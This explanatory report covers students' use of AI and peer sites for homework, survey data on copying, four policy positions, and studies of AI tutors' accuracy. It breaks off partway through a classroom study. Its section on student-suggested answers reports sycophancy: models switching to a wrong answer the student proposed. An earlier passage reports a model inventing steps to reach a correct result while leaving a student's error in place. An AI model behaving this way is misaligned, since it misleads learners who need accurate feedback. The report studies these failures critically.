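# AI homework help: wrong answers, student dependence and human-verified responses

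## How students get help with homework, and what homework is for

Homework is work that a teacher sets for students to do outside lessons, usually alone and unsupervised. Students have therefore always been able to get help with it, and some of that help has meant someone else doing the work. A homework help tool is any service that students use to get answers or explanations for set work, whether software or a person writes the reply. These tools now range from websites where students answer each other's questions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that solve most school problems in seconds.

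### Where the help comes from

Students' oldest sources of homework help are classmates and the answer key at the back of the textbook, and copying from them was common well before AI. In an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, researchers Denise Pope and Victor Lee said that for years before ChatGPT appeared, about 60 to 70 percent of students had reported at least one form of cheating in the previous month.

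Question-and-answer sites let students get homework help from strangers as well as classmates. Brainly, which the Polish entrepreneur Michal Borkowski co-founded in 2009, is one of the largest. *The Company Crowdsourcing Homework Help* (Hess, 2021) quotes Borkowski as saying it had 350 million monthly users, mostly in middle and high school (the company's own count, now five years old). A student searches the existing answers or posts a new question, which can receive up to two answers from other users and from people Brainly calls experts. An answer from another student or an unvetted volunteer is a peer-supplied answer. Some answers carry a green check mark, which means volunteers or staff have reviewed them, though "verified" means different things on different sites.

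Other companies sold answers from people they had hired. Chegg, an American firm that has since lost much of its business to chatbots, sold subscriptions to worked textbook solutions and replies from paid experts. Quizlet, which began with flashcards, also sells textbook solutions. Photo solvers came next. The student points a phone at an equation, and the app shows the steps. Photomath did this from 2014, and Brainly added a Math Solver in 2021.

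ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a general chatbot, an AI assistant that answers whatever people ask and wasn't designed for teaching. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, is another. Students can give these chatbots a word problem, an essay title or a chemistry question, and the chatbots will rewrite their answers to sound like a fifteen-year-old if asked.

AI tutors use much the same technology as general chatbots, but they are instructed to teach, usually by asking questions and giving hints before answers. Khan Academy's Khanmigo was an early example in 2023. Brainly launched an AI tutor the same year. *Brainly Adds AI-Powered Tools to Its Platform* (Lucariello, 2023) describes it as drawing on the site's 250 million moderated answers. By then, Brainly also offered peer answers, reviewed answers, live human tutors and a photo solver, so a parent who knows only that a child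 uses Brainly does not know whether the answers come from people or AI.

### One algebra question, three replies

In a typical homework problem, a cinema sells adult tickets at £9 and child tickets at £5. One evening it sells 40 tickets for £264 in total, and the student has to work out how many were adult tickets.

On a peer site, the student types or scans the question and may find that someone has already asked it. If not, a reply often comes within minutes. The reply will probably include steps, but its quality depends on who wrote it. Suppose the volunteer sets up the algebra correctly but answers 24, the number of child tickets, when the question asked for a different number. Other users can rate the answer down or report it, and moderators may fix it, but a student with homework due in the morning may already have copied it.

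A general chatbot given the same text returns the whole solution. If *a* is the number of adult tickets, there are 40 − *a* child tickets, so 9*a* + 5(40 − *a*) = 264. This simplifies to 4*a* = 64, so *a* = 16. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) points out that everything in a word problem fits into a text prompt, so a student can paste in the question and copy out the final number within seconds. The student can also read the steps or ask why there are 40 − *a* child tickets, but nothing requires them to.

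An AI tutor would normally withhold the answer, 16. It might ask which quantity is unknown, then how many child tickets there must be if *a* of the 40 are for adults, then wait for an equation. If the student writes 9*a* + 5*a* = 264, the tutor can point to the second term and ask what it stands for. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, makes the same distinction between general chatbots and tools built for learning. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* lists guided questions, hints and strategy prompts as features of the learning tools.

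A product labeled an AI tutor may still give students full solutions, however. Brainly's chief technology officer told Lucariello that learners decide what sort of help they want, and step-by-step solutions were among the options. For students who request a full solution and get one, an AI tutor is no different from a chatbot.

### How many students use AI for schoolwork

The highest figure for American schools comes from the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. Adair, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, report that 84% of high-school students used generative AI for schoolwork in May 2025, up from 79% in January. Each survey round had about 600 respondents, the results are unweighted, and "use" includes students who answered "rarely". Between 52% and 61% answered "often" or "sometimes", depending on the month.

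The Pew Research Center got a much lower number a few months later. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, in which 54% said they had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. The Pew sample includes younger children, and the question was about chatbots, a narrower term than generative AI tools. Pew also asked how much of their schoolwork teenagers did with a chatbot's help, which is more useful here, and 10% said all or most of it. 43% said they had used one on a maths problem.

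The Vodafone Foundation's *AI in European Schools* (2025) reports on an Ipsos survey of 7,000 students aged 12 to 17 in Germany, Greece, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. When studying outside school without a teacher's instruction, 56% used AI to find information, 45% to have terms and concepts explained, and 31% to get complete solutions to tasks (students could choose more than one answer). The survey took place in autumn 2024, so the figures are probably higher now. Students who got complete solutions did not necessarily hand them in, and some will have used them to check their own.

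Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates at British universities in December 2025 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, the latest in an annual series from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI). They found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The most common use, at 61%, was having concepts explained. Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment, but that was up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that.

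The largest survey is PISA, which tested more than 760,000 fifteen-year-olds in 2025. Across OECD countries, 46% of students used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's overview. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that 14% never or almost never used one for any of the schoolwork purposes on the questionnaire, and about one in five used one almost daily.

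### Why surveys may understate copying

All these numbers are self-reported, and students have reasons not to be fully truthful. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, note that self-reported estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and their peers'. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI tools, while 90% believed the average student did. In a companion survey, respondents said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework alone.

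Students who see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops may conclude that everyone relies on it, just as students have long overestimated how much their classmates drink. The 30-point gap therefore does not prove that anyone lied. Better evidence comes from list experiments, in which researchers give one group a list of harmless behaviours and a second group the same list plus one sensitive item. Participants report only how many items apply to them, not which ones, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who did the sensitive thing. Nguyen and Goto used this method in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found almost three times as many AI cheaters among Vietnamese undergraduates as they found by asking directly. Rismanchian and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 70 American undergraduates, in which more than half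 of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

Differing definitions of cheating also make students' answers about it hard to interpret. Phi Delta Kappan reports that 49% of students in one American survey had used AI to generate ideas for schoolwork in 2024–25, and teachers and students disagree on whether that is cheating. A student can honestly answer "no" to a question about cheating and still have done something the teacher would object to.

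Pope, who has run such surveys for years, thinks anonymous students are "surprisingly honest", and that if anything they under-report how often they cheat. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study by her team, surveyed 4,354 students at six American high schools and found that self-reported cheating was about as common as before ChatGPT. Records of what students do point the other way. Rismanchian and colleagues examined ten years of logs from ALEKS, an online maths platform, and found that after ChatGPT's release college students' time on word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems, which are hard to paste into a chatbot. In separate placement tests, a similar gap appeared only when students were unsupervised. The logs do not record AI use directly, but it is hard to think of another explanation for that pattern.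 HEPI's 12% is therefore best read as a minimum.

### What homework is for

A teacher sets thirty equations to give students practice in recalling a method and applying it without being shown how. Recalling something from memory strengthens later recall more than looking at it again does, which psychologists call the testing effect. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who reread the passage did slightly better. A week later, they recalled 42% of it, while those who had tested themselves recalled 56%.

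Reading a clear worked solution feels productive, and on the same evening it may even be more productive than struggling with the problem. The advantage of having struggled shows up later, usually at the exam.

Some help still leaves the student with practice. Rismanchian and colleagues contrast a chatbot with a calculator. A student who multiplies 5 by 40 on a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still has to decide what to multiply and why, and judge whether the result makes sense. A student who pastes the whole cinema problem into a chatbot hands over those decisions too, and is outsourcing the work if they submit the result with little effort of their own.

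Homework also shows teachers what to teach again, such as the material behind a question the class got wrong. Adaptive platforms such as ALEKS also depend on students' answers to judge what they know. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that when those answers come from a chatbot, the software may credit students with knowledge they do not have and move them on to harder material. A third purpose of homework is to build habits. The OECD finds that students who spend more time on homework report more perseverance and curiosity, though this may be because persistent students do more homework. Students in its member countries now average about 1.4 hours of homework a day, 11% less than in 2022.

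### Assisted performance and learning

Help can improve a student's assisted performance, which is how well they do on a task while the help is available. It can also improve their learning, which is what they can later do without the help. A closed-book or supervised test measures learning.

Homework marks and learning can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, Dana and Luis are assigned the same ten problems. Dana works alone for forty minutes, gets stuck twice and hands in six correct answers. Luis pastes each problem into a chatbot and hands in ten correct answers after five minutes. On Friday, in a closed-book test on similar problems, Dana gets seven out of ten and Luis gets three. Anyone who saw only the homework marks would have concluded that Luis was the stronger student and that the chatbot was helping him.

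Real-world comparisons are harder to interpret because students choose whether to use AI. In PISA 2025, students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising or drafting outscored those who did by around 20 points in science, which the OECD equates to about a year of schooling. AI use might hold students back, but it might equally be that students who were already struggling use AI more often. The OECD cautions that the gap may reflect who adopts the tools and how they use them.

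A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which students get the tool. The two groups then start out alike on average, in ability, motivation and everything else, so if their scores later differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the tool.

Trials use different tests, so researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. On an exam with an average of 60 and an SD of 15, about two-thirds of students typically score between 45 and 75, and an effect of 0.2 SD equals three marks.

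### A wrong answer and a missing exercise

The student who copied 24 from the peer site got the cinema problem wrong and may also have misunderstood the question. A teacher marking the homework will catch that mistake. The student who copied the correct answer, 16, from the chatbot will get full marks despite having had no practice.

The remedies differ as well. Having a qualified person check every reply would correct the 24 to 16, but a student who copied the answer would still get no practice. It might even encourage copying, since a reliable answer is safer to copy. An AI tutor that gives only hints can keep the student working through every step but still lead them to the wrong number if one of its hints is mistaken.

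## Four views of what should be done

People who agree that a copied answer teaches little disagree about the remedy. Some want to keep answer-giving tools away from students, especially younger ones. Some want to build tools that teach, some want every answer backed by a qualified person or a trusted text, and some want to leave the tools alone and change the homework. Most people hold more than one of these views.

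### Limit students' access

Supporters of limits argue that homework teaches through effort, and that a tool that answers on demand lets students skip that effort. Many students will, because marks reward the finished answer. Children lose more this way than adults do, since they have not yet built the skills they are handing over to the tool. In their view, schools and parents should restrict these tools, at least until someone has shown which uses are harmless.

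In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, compares student dependence on AI to taking a forklift to the gym, which lifts the weights but makes nobody stronger.

An adult who lets a chatbot draft a routine letter usually knows how to write one, but a twelve-year-old who has never planned an essay may never learn how. In *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), the leader of a task force on AI and education at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, calls this "cognitive stunting", by analogy with children whose growth falls behind for lack of food. Doctors identify physical stunting by comparing a child's height with the norm for their age. There is no agreed equivalent for the effect of AI on thinking skills, and the task force's leader wants the US Congress to look into whether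 one is feasible. Cognitive stunting is still a hypothesis about what heavy AI use might do.

The task force's main report, Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world*, came out in January 2026. It draws on consultations with more than 500 students, teachers, parents and technologists in 50 countries, a review of over 400 studies, and a Delphi panel, which collects expert opinion over several rounds. It concludes that the risks of AI in children's education currently overshadow the benefits, largely because the risks are to abilities that children need before they can benefit from anything else.

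The researchers describe a loop in which students hand work to AI, get better grades in less time, and so hand over more. Roytburg (2026), in *‘Students can’t reason’*, links this to incentives, arguing that if students want the best grades for the least time, even high achievers will feel pressure to use AI. But the researchers present the loop as something their participants described. Teachers can often see that a student has stopped doing the work, but they can less easily tell whether the student's ability has declined. In *NEPC Review*, a critique for the National Education Policy Center, Penuel (2026) objects that the report does not weigh its evidence systematically, which is a serious fault when the evidence ranges from interviews to published research.

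The leader of the Brookings task force distinguishes "narrow" use, which a teacher plans as part of good instruction, from "wide" use, in which children deal directly with general chatbots. He or she considers wide use the greater danger, and most homework help from a chatbot is wide use. Brookings does not ask for a ban, and its 2026 brief of recommendations mentions age limits on access only as a possibility for researchers and education systems to examine.

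Friedler and Turner Lee (2025), in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI*, want to ban generative AI for essays, homework, study help and coding projects, except in classes about AI itself. They concede that nobody knows whether all uses harm learning, but schools took years to act on phones, and they think education is too important to wait for conclusive research again. Friedler, who teaches computer science, has seen third-year students stare at blank screens because they had relied on AI tools to get through the introductory courses. Computer science teachers call this the "junior-year wall". This is an anecdote, but it suggests that the damage can stay hidden until students meet a task the tool cannot do, which would happen later with better tools.

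Many teachers share the worry without wanting a ban. *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (Ipsos, 2026) reports on an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 American schoolteachers in spring 2026. In the poll, 55% called AI mostly a way for students to avoid work, but 78% wanted schools to teach responsible use of it.

Some school districts have already restricted AI. Walker (2026) reports in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that New York City blocked AI for about 600,000 students up to eighth grade, while Los Angeles suspended its use on school devices for the 2026–27 school year. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York is switching off AI features in 38 software products, but that officials admit they have little hard data on how much AI the city's schools were using.

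The weakest premise is that limits would work. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, describes turning off generative AI across a whole district as very difficult and perhaps impossible. Limiting its use for homework is harder still, because a rule about classrooms or school laptops does not cover students' own phones at home. Such a rule may influence what parents allow, but it may not change what students do at home.

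### Build tools that teach

One-to-one tutoring is among the most effective kinds of help a student can get, and most families and schools cannot pay for it. If software can do enough of what a tutor does, such as finding a student's mistake and asking a question that exposes it, many more students could get this help. On this view, a chatbot that hands over finished solutions is badly designed for teaching, and companies should design a better one.

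*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a paper by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, which British schools use, opens with this argument about cost. Sal Khan founded Khan Academy, the nonprofit behind Khanmigo. In a 2023 talk, he made a bigger promise, that AI would give "every student on the planet" a personal tutor.

Brookings agrees with much of this. In its brief, it calls for tools that "teach, not tell" and argues that AI tools don't have to give a complete answer in one step. Designers could make students think before getting help. For example, a writing tutor could ask a student to name three weaknesses in an essay before commenting on it. Designers could also break explanations into small pieces, or build a tutor that disagrees with students instead of flattering them.

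The case is most persuasive for students whose realistic alternative to an imperfect AI tutor may be no individual help at all. GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) describes a programme that uses AI to create lessons in Dari, Pashto and English and sends them over WhatsApp to Afghan girls, whom the Taliban bar from secondary school. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Walker that students with special needs and those learning English also benefit from technology that adapts lessons, and that schools "shouldn't throw that out".

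Even so, the promise depends on students wanting a tutor more than the answer. Khan now has doubts about this. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said of Khanmigo in a Chalkbeat interview, which the Miami Herald published as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which most never do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, added that students are not good at asking questions, and an AI tutor can respond only to what they ask.

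Khan Academy treats this as another design problem. Its *Learning in the Open* describes a new version of Khanmigo that offers help while a student works on a problem, without waiting for a question, and that gives different help before and after a first attempt. The organisation also says the tutor does not replace teachers or practice, a much smaller claim than Khan's in 2023. The redesign may help students who are willing to work but do not know what to ask, though it does less for those who don't want to work. The superintendent of an Indiana district told Chalkbeat that students can use Khanmigo at home and "it won't give them the answer", but they can also open ChatGPT there.

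### Put a reliable source behind each answer

Students usually ask for help because they do not understand something, so they struggle to judge the reply. If AI tools sometimes give wrong answers that students accept and remember, someone who knows the subject has to check the answers, or students should use a text that someone has already checked.

Some answers are easier to test than others. In the cinema problem, a student who suspects that 24 adult tickets is wrong can work out that 24 at £9 and 16 at £5 come to £296, not £264. There is no similar calculation for testing a false but plausible account of why a war began. Even in maths, a student who is lost may not think to put the answer back into the question.

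Answer sites have built businesses on this need for trust, Brainly with its check marks and Chegg with its paid experts. Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking, a company that assesses pupils' writing, proposes a more demanding standard in the company's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*. She thinks AI tutors should have to beat not only human tutors but also the technology schools already had, including textbooks and intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of software that adapts exercises to students' responses. Both can get close to zero errors, especially by a second edition. A publisher can correct a textbook mistake for every later reader, but a chatbot writes each reply afresh, so correcting one reply does not guarantee that the next student gets a better one.

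She considers explanations overrated and believes sets of very good questions teach more. This is another reason accuracy matters to her, since a question has to be precise to be useful. She also asks how a tutor on a screen can supply the structure and discipline of a classroom.

Christodoulou has since partly changed her mind. The LearnLM and Eedi trial, in which human tutors approved or edited each message before a student saw it, persuaded her that an AI tutor could make far fewer mistakes than she had thought possible. But she still worries that rare errors add up. She imagines a student exchanging 50 messages with a chatbot in every maths lesson, five lessons a week for 35 weeks. That makes 8,750 messages a year, so even one error per thousand would mean about nine mistakes. A student alone with a chatbot also has no classmates to notice a mistake, whereas when a teacher gets something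 wrong in front of thirty children, two or three look puzzled and somebody puts a hand up.

The value of human checking depends on how often the tools are wrong, and the argument for it is most open to doubt on this point. If errors on ordinary school questions have become rare, a human checker adds cost and delay for little gain, and the checker will make mistakes too. The value of checking may also differ between rich and poor students. Rebecca Winthrop, who co-wrote the Brookings report, told NPR that the free tools students can most easily get may be the least accurate, and that schools will have to pay more for accurate information. Christodoulou acknowledges that carefully checked text also has a drawback, and compares ready-made hints to a customer-service menu where none of the options matches your question.

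### Change the assignment

The last view is that AI is the latest form of an old problem. Teachers give marks for work they did not see students do, and students want good marks without spending much time. Restrictions, well-designed tutors and checked answers do not change this, because a student who dislikes one source of answers can go to another. As long as unsupervised work earns marks, some students will outsource it, and teachers will learn little from the marks. On this view, teachers should either stop grading such work or supervise it.

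Miller (2026) argues in *AI's learning penalty is avoidable* that no homework is safe from AI now, so teachers should treat it as practice rather than grade it. Miller still thinks students can use AI without learning less if they put in the work. Many teachers have already moved in this direction. In the Ipsos poll, 39% said they were requiring more work by hand, and 39% said they were requiring more work in class. American students also reported cheating long before ChatGPT, which supports the argument because removing AI would only return schools to a system in which many students cheated.

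Brookings wants a broader change, with less "transactional task completion", meaning work that students do only to hand it in. Its brief blames much of the harm on adding a powerful technology to schools that have changed little since the nineteenth century. One secondary-school student described school to the researchers as "memorize, recite, forget". If the work seemed worth doing, students would have less reason to give it to a machine. That may be true of a project on a local river, but it is harder to apply to thirty equations, which are dull though useful.

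Ending grades for homework gives students less reason to cheat, but also less reason to do the homework. Keen students may practise anyway, but others may stop, and those who used to copy may hand in nothing. Moving practice into lessons avoids this problem but takes up lesson time that teachers now use for other things.

### Who stands to gain

Many of the people making these arguments have money or reputation at stake. Google built LearnLM, and its team ran and reported the trial with Eedi on Eedi's platform. Khan Academy is a nonprofit, but OpenAI approached it before ChatGPT's release and gave it early access to GPT-4, the model behind Khanmigo. Google now works with Khan Academy too. *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (Carter, 2026) announced visual aids and practice materials that use Google's Gemini models. Answer sites need customers to believe that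 a free chatbot's reply is not good enough. Christodoulou has no affiliation with Eedi or Google, but her company is developing AI feedback on writing.

Teachers' organisations also have ties to the industry. According to Brookings' brief, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic pledged $23 million to the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, for a centre that trains teachers to use AI. Friedler and Turner Lee cite the industry's push into classrooms as one reason for a ban. The financial interests behind limits and redesigned homework are less obvious, though publishers of printed textbooks could gain from limits, and companies that run supervised tests could gain if homework stopped counting towards grades.

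This affects which products get tested and who chooses the measure of success, even though it doesn't make an argument wrong, so independent trials deserve extra weight.

### Where the views fit together

A school could act on all four views at once by keeping general chatbots away from younger children, giving older ones an AI tutor that withholds answers, having teachers check the material the tutor uses, and basing grades on supervised work. New York's policy already combines two of them, with a ban up to eighth grade and limited use in high school. The LearnLM and Eedi trial paired a tutor designed to ask questions with people who checked its messages.

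The four views conflict when a school has to choose. Teachers who check AI replies have less time to supervise practice. A ban wide enough to stop copying also takes the AI tutor away from students who have nobody else to ask. Supporters of a ban want proof of safety before children use the tools, while developers need children to use them to find out what works. Demombynes warns that the effects of students using AI on their own could outweigh the gains from carefully designed tools. If so, a very good tutor might improve learning for its users while learning across the country fell.

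### Questions that evidence could answer

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom a fifteen-year-old should have. Much of it turns on questions of fact:

1. How often do the tools that students actually use, including the free versions, give wrong answers to school questions? Subject experts can mark a sample of replies and compare the error rate with that of textbooks, human tutors and peer-supplied answers. A very low rate would weaken the case for checking every reply.

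2. Do students notice wrong answers, and does accepting them do lasting harm? Researchers can plant errors in a lesson, count how many students catch them, and test everyone later. If students catch most errors, they have less need of a checker.

3. What happens to supervised exam results when students start using AI for homework on their own? A fall, compared with similar students who did not start, would support limits or a change in the assignment. If results hold steady among students who still put in the time, the lost practice is a likelier cause than the tool itself.

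4. Do students learn more from hints than from complete answers? A randomised trial can compare the two on a later test without AI. The case for better design needs hints to win on that test, whatever happens to homework marks.

5. Will students use a tutor that withholds answers when a chatbot that supplies them is available? Usage records have to cover everyone who was offered the tutor, since keen users are likely to be unusual students.

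6. Does reliance on AI last after the tool is gone? Researchers would have to take it away and follow students for months, measuring both their skills and their willingness to start a problem alone. A quick recovery would count against cognitive stunting.

7. Does checking by people remove enough errors to justify its cost, and does it change how much students copy? A trial could give some students checked replies and others unchecked ones, then compare their errors, their copying and their results on a closed-book test.

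8. Do school bans reduce AI use at home, and do students still do homework that earns no marks? Districts that change their rules at different times offer a natural comparison, provided that researchers measure what students do and don't rely on what they admit to.

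## How often the answers are wrong

A homework help tool can get the cinema problem wrong in three ways. It can give a wrong final answer, as the volunteer who wrote 24 did. It can misjudge the student's work, perhaps by praising 9*a* + 5*a* = 264 or by rejecting a correct solution that starts from the child tickets. It can miss the context, for example by misreading a price in a photo of the question or by using simultaneous equations with a class that hasn't learned them.

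Most accuracy figures for AI measure final answers, and the best models now get few of those wrong on school questions. Errors in judging a student's work and failures to account for context are harder to eliminate. They mainly affect students who are trying to learn, because students who only want something to copy don't show the AI any work.

### Final answers

*广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), by the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), tested eight AI models on that year's questions from the gaokao, China's demanding university entrance exam. Each model had one attempt at its highest reasoning setting, and two experienced teachers marked the essays and longer answers blind. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for the top science-track total with 708 out of 750, which would put a human candidate among the best in Guangdong.

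Every model lost some marks on its essay, so the missing 42 marks are not a count of wrong answers. On maths alone, 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) reports that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao scored 150 out of 150. This is weaker evidence, because the Chinese technology site built its article around that one product. But the newspaper's test also found that most models scored similarly on easy and middling maths questions and differed more on the hardest ones.

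Physics results are similar. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 answered every quantum mechanics question correctly, and ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 99%. Average scores across the subjects were in the mid-to-high 90s, although the models repeatedly had difficulty with a few electromagnetism questions. Early ChatGPT was far worse. Its maths help failed Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari's quality checks on about a third of problems, whereas tutors in the LearnLM and Eedi trial recorded only five factual errors.

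Students do not always get the best model, though. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, many of them at school or university level. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got about 84% right, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano got 68%. Arvin notes that OpenAI has sometimes given smaller models to people without a subscription, so two students who both use ChatGPT may get help of quite different quality.

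Those models are now old, but weaker models still fall behind as questions get harder. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) compares models from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on course assignments. The models were nearly perfect on Python programming and easy game theory, but the earlier ones made more mistakes on medium and hard game theory.

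A right answer can also come with faulty working. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test built from high-school exam questions, scores the outcome and the process separately. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 for outcomes and 77 for process, and GPT-5 scored 83 and 56. Students who study the steps, rather than copying only the final answer, may learn faulty reasoning. Wang Yuxin, a final-year school student in Tianjin, uploads photos of her wrong answers and asks an AI tool to explain them. In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), she says the tool sometimes gives wrong steps on less common physics questions, and she then goes back to her textbook and her teachers' explanations.

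### Judging a student's work

A model that can solve a problem may still miss the mistake in someone else's attempt. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models 1,002 wrong attempts at primary-school word problems and asked them to find the first wrong step. The best two found it about 55% of the time, compared with 18% for picking a step at random. One of the six, Llama 3.1 405B, gets about 97% of such word problems right but found the first mistake in only half of the attempts.

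Even with the correct solution supplied, the best model reached only 64%. Students often use a different method from the official solution, or split it into more steps, so their steps don't match the official ones. Some models did better when they first rewrote the official solution to follow the student's method. But a model Alibaba had tuned for solving maths problems got worse with more help. When it tried to correct a student's solution, it often left the original mistake in place and invented further steps to reach the right answer.

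Models have since improved at recognising students' mistakes. In *TutorGym* (2025), no model from 2024 did better than a coin toss at recognising incorrect steps. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), four newer chatbots recognised a student's mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases, but they pointed to the right place in only 72.5% to 78% and made the student's next step clear in 46.5% to 63.5%. An automatic evaluator scored the responses. The conversations also came from a collection about students' mistakes and confusion, so a chatbot that found fault with everything would have scored well on recognition.

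A proper test has to include good work too, especially work that differs from the model answer. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, built one from logic proofs, in which a student derives a conclusion from given statements by fixed rules. For example, a student might be given the statements "if it rains, the match is off" and "the match is on", and asked to prove that it isn't raining. The ideal next step is to conclude exactly that. Rewriting the first statement as "either it isn't raining or the match is off" is valid but makes the proof longer. Concluding that it is raining would be wrong.

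The researchers took 516 unfinished proofs from the records of a university tutoring system and mapped every valid next step. Seven models each played a student, proposing a step and a reason for it. Each model then judged its own proposals in three feedback roles, each given a different amount of the official solution. This produced 10,836 pairs of solution and feedback (516 × 7 × 3).

All seven did very well on ideal steps, scoring 94% to 99% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They did much worse on everything else:

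| Model | Valid alternatives rejected | Wrong steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected few valid alternatives mainly because it approved nearly everything, and Llama approved few wrong steps because it rejected nearly everything that departed from the official solution. Giving the models more information about the solution made almost no difference. In one of the three roles, the model reviewed earlier feedback on the same step and often repeated its mistakes.

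These percentages probably overstate the problem for a current AI tutor. The models are old, and a model is poorly suited to catching a wrong step it has just reasoned its way to. The marking was also strict, since a true statement counted as wrong if the reason for it was wrong. The pattern is still worrying for teaching, because accurate judgement matters more for students who have made a mistake or found another route than for those who match the model answer.

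Wrong reasoning is harder to catch when it leads to the right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick gives wrong answers for most other fractions. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examined real responses from the Eedi platform and found that AI models tend to miss such misconceptions. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the failures, so question writers could avoid many of them by choosing numbers for which the wrong method gives a wrong answer.

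Subjects without a single correct method, such as law, are also difficult for chatbots. In the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane describe SmartTest, a chatbot that they supplied with questions and model answers for a criminal law course. In trials in 2023, between 40% and 54% of conversations about invented cases contained some inaccurate or misleading feedback, compared with 6% to 27% of conversations about short factual questions. They later tried newer models, including ChatGPT-4.5, and saw no consistent improvement. However, they replayed only exchanges that had gone badly the first time, so the results don't show the newer models' overall error rate.

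### When the student suggests an answer

Students often ask a chatbot to confirm an answer they already have in mind. Arvin tested the effect of this by asking the same multiple-choice questions with and without a student's guess. In some versions the student asked whether a particular answer was right, and in others the student hesitated between two answers.

GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by about as much when the student mentioned the right one. On one question, the model gave the correct option, B, a probability of 64%. When the student asked whether the answer was C, the model gave C a probability of 99%.

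The worst case, 15 points, came from the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano. The gap between helpful and misleading wording was about 30 points for that model and 8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an answer the student had mentioned on 19% of questions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and 4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 came out nearly a year after GPT-4o, so this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, does not necessarily decrease with each release.

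Arvin told the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through the problem first. A chatbot that solves the problem before replying can compare its own result with the student's guess, and current models may well be harder to sway. Where the guess still affects the reply, it favours students who already know the material. A student who wrongly guesses that the cinema sold 24 adult tickets needs a reliable reply more than one who correctly guesses 16, but is less likely to get it.

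### Missing the context

Many students photograph a question instead of typing it. In *LiveK12Bench*, four leading models scored between 83% and 93% when they received questions as text, with pictures where needed, but only between 44% and 60% when the whole question was an image. Newer models may read images better, but students who use a photo solver should still check that the app has copied the question correctly. This takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject.

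A tool may also read the question correctly but, unlike a teacher, have no information about what the class has covered unless the student includes it. 羊城晚报 reports that in the gaokao test, Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on a final maths problem for using a symbol from university mathematics. Wang similarly complained that the AI's answers in Chinese literature could be formulaic and out of line with the marking scheme.

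AI tutors have the most trouble following the context when it keeps changing. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) tested an AI tutor in German classrooms in December 2025. The tutor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Preview, a Google model that takes in speech and images of the user's screen and replies aloud. Twenty-three children aged 9 to 13 used it for about 45 minutes while working in Scratch, a programming language in which children snap coloured blocks together. Their first task was to make a cat walk in a square.

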